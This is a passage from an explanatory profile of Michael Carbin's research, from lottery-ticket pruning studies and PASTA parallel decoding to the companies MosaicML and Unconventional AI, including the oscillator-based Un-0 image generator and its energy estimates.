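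full training runs. Training the resulting ticket would cost 0.107 of a run, a saving of 0.893, so you'd have to use it five times to break even. Frankle and colleagues cite evidence that rewound subnetworks transfer between image tasks, which makes reuse possible. But common hardware doesn't necessarily run faster when the zeros lie scattered through a network.

A fast way to choose the right weights before training would avoid most of this computation. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, including Carbin, tested the leading proposals in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020). SNIP estimates how much each weight affects the loss, GraSP is designed to preserve the flow of gradients through the network, and SynFlow avoids cutting off a whole layer. They also tested removing the smallest starting weights. On VGG-16, SNIP and SynFlow could remove 59% of the weights without losing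 accuracy, compared with 20% for random pruning and 93.1% for pruning after training. On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, none of the methods that prune before training could remove more weights than random pruning without losing accuracy.

Frankle and colleagues then shuffled which weights each method removed within every layer, keeping the number removed the same. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, so the methods were useful for deciding what proportion of each layer to remove, but not which individual weights. Shuffling does reduce accuracy when a network is pruned in the ordinary way, after training. The same methods did better when applied partway through training, but they didn't match the full network's accuracy until nearly halfway through, if at all.

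### The hypothesis in 2025 and 2026

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, conclude that the hypothesis holds broadly but that lottery tickets haven't become a practical method. The first conclusion seems too generous to the hypothesis as originally worded, given the failures on ImageNet. For the second, they quote Frankle, who said in 2023 that people shouldn't be working on lottery tickets as a research area, although the original paper still had lessons for how to do science. They also credit the hypothesis with influencing later work on pruning, quantization and more efficient fine-tuning.

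Researchers still disagree about what makes a ticket work. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, suggest that a mask fails with new starting weights because it no longer lines up with the solution training finds. The units in a layer have no natural order, so a different start can lead to much the same network with its units shuffled. Rearranging the mask to match the new order improved accuracy, including on ImageNet. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) covers networks whose weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers. In two such networks, new starting weights worked about as well as the originals, provided each layer kept the same share of its weights. This weakens the case that a ticket depends on its original starting weights, at least for this kind of network.

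In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) built a small artificial task where they could see which features a network used. The network's winning tickets started out close to their final features. Frankle and Carbin found that winning weights move a long way, but both findings can be true because distance between features isn't the same as distance between weights.

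Some researchers have pursued a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the subnetwork works without any training of its weights. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) reports 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from an untrained image Transformer with half its weights removed, compared with 87.26% for the fully trained network.

*Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture* (2020) had already shown that rewinding could compete with ordinary pruning on a 60-million-parameter Transformer for language, with up to 85% of the weights removed. Repeating the search on large language models would take far too much computation. In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) instead pruned language models during a single training run. Carbin's student Tian Jin led this work, but Carbin was not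 an author. Starting to prune after 25% of the training computation and stopping at 75% gave nearly the best results. The pruned model matched a dense one trained with the same computation and was smaller at the end. Its quality depended on the average number of parameters during training. Most of these models started with fewer than 500 million parameters, though a check with more than a billion gave similar results.

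*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In pretrained language models, training a large enough random subset of the parameters reliably works, so there's no need to search for one special ticket. This result has little bearing on the original hypothesis, which is about networks with random weights, but it suggests that the choice of subnetwork matters much less once a model has learned a lot.

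### Predicting processor speed

Carbin's group also used neural networks to model processor speed in Ithemal and DiffTune. DiffTune looks for simulator settings that are hard to get right by hand, because engineers can see only part of what happens inside a modern processor and have to infer the rest from timings.

Gradient descent requires information about how a small change in each setting would affect the error, which an ordinary simulator doesn't provide. DiffTune therefore trains a neural network to imitate the simulator, uses gradient descent on the imitation to find settings that fit the measured timings, and puts those settings into the real simulator. In his talk *Engineering Uncertain Computations*, Carbin (2021) said the resulting models predicted the speed of programs on modern Intel processors better than the handcrafted models in LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit. He also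 used DiffTune as an example of how hard it is to debug and verify systems built on noisy measurements.

### Writing parts of an answer in parallel

Carbin's recent work on language models aims to make them answer faster. He and Jonathan Ragan-Kelley advised *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), an MIT dissertation on efficient inference. A language model normally writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on all the earlier ones, even though some parts of an answer, such as two items in a list, may have little to do with each other. In *Learning to Keep a Promise* (2025), Jin, Cheng and colleagues, with Carbin as senior author, trained a model to mark such parts itself. Their system, PASTA, has the model leave a placeholder with a topic and an estimated length. A separate process writes that part while the main one continues, and a second kind of marker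 makes the main process wait until all the parts are ready.

Suppose an answer has a 60-token introduction, two independent parts of 100 tokens each and a 40-token conclusion. Writing it in order takes 300 steps. Writing the two parts in parallel takes 60 + 100 + 40 = 200 steps, which is 1.5 times as fast if we ignore the markers.

Jin and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to add markers to about 87,000 example answers, working from seven examples written by people. They trained Gemma 7B, a small open model, on the results. They then had it write ten answers to each prompt and scored each one as

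speedup + λ · quality

where a larger λ puts more weight on quality. Further training pushed the model toward the best answer and away from the worst.

They tested PASTA on 805 prompts, with GPT-4 comparing its answers with those of a similar model that wrote in order. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The most careful version won 52.3% of the comparisons and was 1.21 times as fast, while the fastest won 42.9% and was 1.93 times as fast. An earlier method that looked for lists and paragraphs won 41.2% at 1.6 times the speed.

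The approach has a precedent in approximate computing, where researchers loosened the synchronization between parallel parts of a program and accepted slightly different results. PASTA offers no guarantee like Rely's, and its quality scores come from another language model. Jin and colleagues also ran only one request at a time. A busy service can keep its chips occupied by handling many requests together, so it might gain less from PASTA.

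## The companies: MosaicML, Databricks and Unconventional AI

Carbin's pruning research led to his first company, MosaicML. In 2020 Naveen Rao unexpectedly emailed Carbin and Frankle to propose that they start a business, having read a paper of theirs about shrinking neural networks without losing performance. Rao had already sold one AI startup, the chip designer Nervana, to Intel, and Hanlin Tang, a colleague from Nervana, joined them. This account comes from MIT EECS's *Helping nonexperts build advanced generative AI models*, which lists both Frankle and Carbin among MosaicML's co-founders.

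Other sources give Carbin a lesser title. Harvard's Kempner Institute, where Frankle was an affiliate, names only Rao and Tang as founders and calls Carbin "Founding Adviser" in *Generative AI Platform Developed by Kempner’s Jonathan Frankle Acquired by Databricks* (2023). MIT ILP also lists him as a founding advisor. That was probably his formal title, and "co-founder" fits him only in the loose sense that he was there at the start. The title doesn't prove that his role was small, since the Kempner Institute also gives it to Frankle, who led the company's research as chief scientist. But none of these accounts describes what Carbin did at MosaicML, so the company's results are weak evidence about his contribution.

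### Seventeen small changes

Winning tickets cost too much to find, so they were no use for making a single training run cheaper. MosaicML's founders instead read up on other people's techniques for speeding up training and combined several of them. According to MIT EECS, they trained an image classifier four times as fast as anyone had before. Frankle recalled that it took about 17 changes, each of which helped a little. If the gains simply multiplied, each change would have needed to speed up training by only about 8.5%:

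1.085¹⁷ ≈ 4.0

Real gains don't multiply so neatly, because two changes may save the same work.

Training time is the number of steps times the time per step, and a technique can reduce either. One well-known method begins training on images shrunk to half their width and height. These have a quarter of the pixels, so a step takes roughly a quarter of the time. If half the steps use small images, training takes

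0.5 · 0.25 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.625

of the original time, which is 1.6 times as fast. The network may end up less accurate, though, so a speedup means little unless the final accuracy is the same. MIT EECS gives neither the accuracy nor the hardware behind the fourfold figure. A speedup in image classification also doesn't tell you how much the same changes would help a language model.

The paper on shrinking networks brought the founders together, but pruning and winning tickets don't appear to have been part of the product. MIT EECS doesn't mention them among the company's techniques, and the Kempner Institute says Frankle's team changed the training algorithm itself.

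MosaicML sold a platform on which customers could train, improve and monitor open-source models using their own data. In 2023 it also released an open-source language model from its MPT family and a library of its training methods. Beltran (2023), in *Databricks says it’s buying MosaicML in a bid to ‘democratize A.I.’*, names five customers, including the Allen Institute for AI and the coding company Replit. Two venture capital executives told Beltran that customers could save millions of dollars, and weeks or months of work, by using the platform instead of a Google or Microsoft product. The customer list is decent evidence that organizations with technical staff found the platform useful. The savings are harder to believe, because Beltran doesn't name the executives or give a worked comparison.

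### The sale and DBRX

Databricks, which sells software for storing and analyzing company data, announced on June 26, 2023 that it would buy MosaicML for $1.3 billion. MosaicML was two years old, had 62 employees and had raised $64 million. Beltran reported that the price included retention pay for MosaicML's employees. Databricks paid in its own stock, which didn't yet trade publicly, so MosaicML's investors couldn't cash out and their eventual return would depend on the value of Databricks.

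The price shows that Databricks badly wanted MosaicML in mid-2023, when many businesses were looking for a way to build their own language models. The price alone isn't enough to work out how much of MosaicML's value came from its software and how much from its staff, let alone from Carbin himself.

In March 2024 Databricks released DBRX, an open-source language model. MIT EECS called it one of the best general-purpose open models yet built, and Frankle, by then at Databricks, called it the best. He thought the tools mattered more than the model, because Databricks sold the tools it had used to build DBRX and customers could build something similar with them. He also said that DBRX beat closed models after a little fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), though not at everything. Newer open models have long since surpassed DBRX. Databricks merged MosaicML's platform into its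 own products under the name Mosaic AI. Rao became head of AI at Databricks, then left to start another company.

### A computer that isn't built around arithmetic

Unconventional AI has four founders: Rao, Carbin, Sara Achour of Stanford and the former Google engineer MeeLan Lee. Achour co-wrote the Chisel paper with Carbin. Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed led the company's first funding round, which raised $475 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion in December 2025. Two of the other investors, Lux Capital and DCVC, had also backed MosaicML. Unconventional AI had no product at the time, so investors based the valuation on the founders and the size of the market. Rao said the company might eventually raise $1 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

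Unconventional AI aims to make AI a thousand times more energy-efficient, and Krishnamoorthy sets a five-year timeline in the company slides *The next substrate for intelligence*. He also describes a trap in which researchers design AI around matrix multiplication, the multiplying and adding that a layer of a neural network does, because current chips do it well. Chip makers then improve matrix multiplication because researchers use it. A very different kind of computer might be better, but nobody has algorithms for it.

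Unconventional AI wants the physics of a circuit to do the computing. When a charged capacitor drains through a resistor, its voltage after time t is

V(t) = V₀ · e^(−t/RC)

where V₀ is the starting voltage, R the resistance and C the capacitance. A digital chip would need a series of multiplications and additions to work out this curve, switching many transistors each time. The capacitor follows it anyway. The trouble is that few people need a draining capacitor, and a useful computer needs a circuit whose natural behavior can be trained to do something valuable.

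### How Un-0 makes images

The company's first attempt is Un-0, an image generator that it released in June 2026. Un-0 uses coupled oscillators, which Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) compares to metronomes standing on the same table. Each oscillator i has a phase θᵢ, its position in the cycle, which changes according to

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural speed, and Kᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j pulls on oscillator i.

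With two oscillators that pull on each other with equal strength K, the gap between their phases, φ = θ₂ − θ₁, changes at the rate

dφ/dt = (ω₂ − ω₁) − 2K sin φ

If their natural speeds are the same and K is positive, the gap shrinks to zero and they move in lockstep. If K is negative, they end up half a cycle apart. If the second is naturally faster by 1 and K is 1, the gap settles where sin φ = ½, which is 30 degrees. But if K is only 0.4, the pull can never make up for the difference in speed, and they drift forever. (Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* states that any two connected oscillators eventually fall into the same rhythm. That's only true if the connection is strong enough.)

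Thousands of coupled oscillators can produce very complicated patterns, and Un-0 learns couplings that lead to patterns it can turn into pictures. To draw a volcano, the program starts the main group of oscillators at random phases. A smaller group, set to a configuration that stands for "volcano", pulls on the main group, which doesn't pull back. After a fixed time, the program reads all the phases, and a decoder with its own learned parameters converts them into colored pixels. Different random starts give different volcanoes.

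The couplings serve as the weights do in an ordinary network, and they make up most of the model. The version with 4,096 oscillators has 4,096², or about 16.8 million, possible couplings in its main group. It has 19.4 million parameters in total, 2.3 million of them in the decoder. There are six models, with between 1,024 and 16,384 oscillators, according to SiliconANGLE's *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (2026). The trained parameters are public, according to Unconventional AI's model card, *Un-0*, so outsiders can check the images.

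### Image quality

Unconventional AI measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. A standard image classifier turns every real and generated picture into a list of numbers, and FID compares the statistics of the two sets. If each picture gave just one number, with mean m and standard deviation s, the distance would be

(m_real − m_generated)² + (s_real − s_generated)²

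The first term penalizes pictures that are wrong on average, and the second penalizes a set that is too uniform or too varied. The full version does the same with thousands of numbers per picture and accounts for how they vary together.

| Test | Oscillators | FID |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 11.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8.76 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 6,656 | 8.41 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 16,384 | 6.74 |

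On CIFAR-10, using four times as many oscillators reduced FID (lower is better) by a fifth but required about sixteen times as many couplings.

The company compared Un-0 with models including Google's BigGAN, from 2018, and OpenAI's iDDPM, from 2021. It said Un-0's quality was similar to that of established kinds of image generator when they first appeared, but warned that the scores weren't measured in exactly the same way. It also acknowledged, Live Science reported, that conventional generators still produce better images and need fewer parameters for a given quality. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* went much further and put Un-0 on a par with Stable Diffusion, which makes large pictures from written descriptions, although Un-0 makes only tiny ones from a fixed list of categories.

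An outside group soon got better results with a similar design. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation*, required each pair of oscillators to pull equally on each other, which halves the number of couplings to store. They also chose the image category by adjusting one setting per oscillator, so a chip could switch from generating a cat to generating a ship without rewriting any couplings. Their model, with 4,096 oscillators, had an FID of 5.37 on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.86 for Un-0 on the same variant of the metric (lower is better). It had 10.75 million parameters, while Un-0 had 19.43 million.

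Sun and colleagues then removed the oscillators and fed the decoder random numbers, shifted by a learned amount for each category. The average score worsened from 5.41 to 10.14, so the oscillators had contributed. Oscillators with random, untrained couplings scored 10.02, hardly better than none. But even the decoder alone beat the smallest Un-0, which scored 11.16 on this measure. The training methods may differ, so this isn't a fair test of what Un-0's own oscillators contribute, but it shows that a respectable score on small images can come largely from the decoder.

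### Energy savings on paper

Un-0 ran as a simulation on ordinary hardware, so it saved no energy. The simulation also still relies on matrix multiplication, the operation current chips do best. Because sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) = sin θⱼ cos θᵢ − cos θⱼ sin θᵢ, a program can calculate the total pull on every oscillator by multiplying the table of couplings by a list of sines and a list of cosines.

The Un-0 simulation is good evidence that people can train coupled oscillators to make recognizable images, which wasn't obvious beforehand. Unconventional AI went too far when it wrote that Un-0 validates the idea that physical systems can run modern AI more efficiently than today's hardware, because whether a chip could do this with less energy depends on the circuits.

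Two groups have estimated how much energy such circuits would use. *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (Wang, 2026), which Achour co-wrote, gave the first estimate of 23 microjoules per image for an oscillator circuit, about a hundredth of what digital hardware would need. The images were handwritten digits and items of clothing, which are much simpler than ImageNet photographs. Wang also found that a practical chip would need few connections and low precision, since more connections and higher precision increase its area and power use. The design therefore connects oscillators only to their neighbors on a grid and stores each coupling in 4 bits. Un-0's largest model has about 268 million possible couplings in its main group, so the company would have to find a way to build them all or use far fewer.

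Sun and colleagues made the other estimate, for a related circuit that uses voltages instead of oscillators. They simulated a 64-element version at the level of individual transistors and projected the results to 4,096 elements. The main circuit would use about 0.11 microjoules per image. With the decoder running on specialized low-energy hardware, the total would be 5.9 microjoules, with less than 2% used by the main circuit and nearly all the rest by the decoder. To reach a thousandfold saving, Unconventional AI would therefore have to run the whole system, including the decoder, on a thousandth of today's energy.

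Analog circuits are also inexact, a problem Carbin studied in his doctorate. Sun and colleagues trained the models with couplings stored in only 4 or 5 bits and with random errors of up to 5%, and the image scores worsened by less than 0.5. Rely's guarantee wouldn't help much here, because an analog voltage is almost never exactly right. Chisel's combined guarantee on error size and probability would fit better, but Un-0 comes with neither kind of guarantee.

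### Test chips and NeuReality

In June 2026 The Next Web reported that Unconventional AI had fewer than 50 employees and hadn't built a physical chip. Rao planned to sell computing instead of chips. Customers would send prompts to the company's machines over an ordinary network connection.

On October 26 Unconventional AI announced that it was buying NeuReality, an Israeli startup that had already developed several AI chips. About 40 people were to join, nearly doubling Unconventional AI's staff. Rao had served on NeuReality's board. The price is undisclosed. In a Reuters story carried by KSL, *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*, Rao said Unconventional AI had developed its first test chip and had nearly finished a second. It had originally expected to spend three years on research and to need five years to develop a product, but AI tools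 had sped up the work, and it now needed engineers with experience getting chips into production. The story gives no measurements of either chip's energy use.
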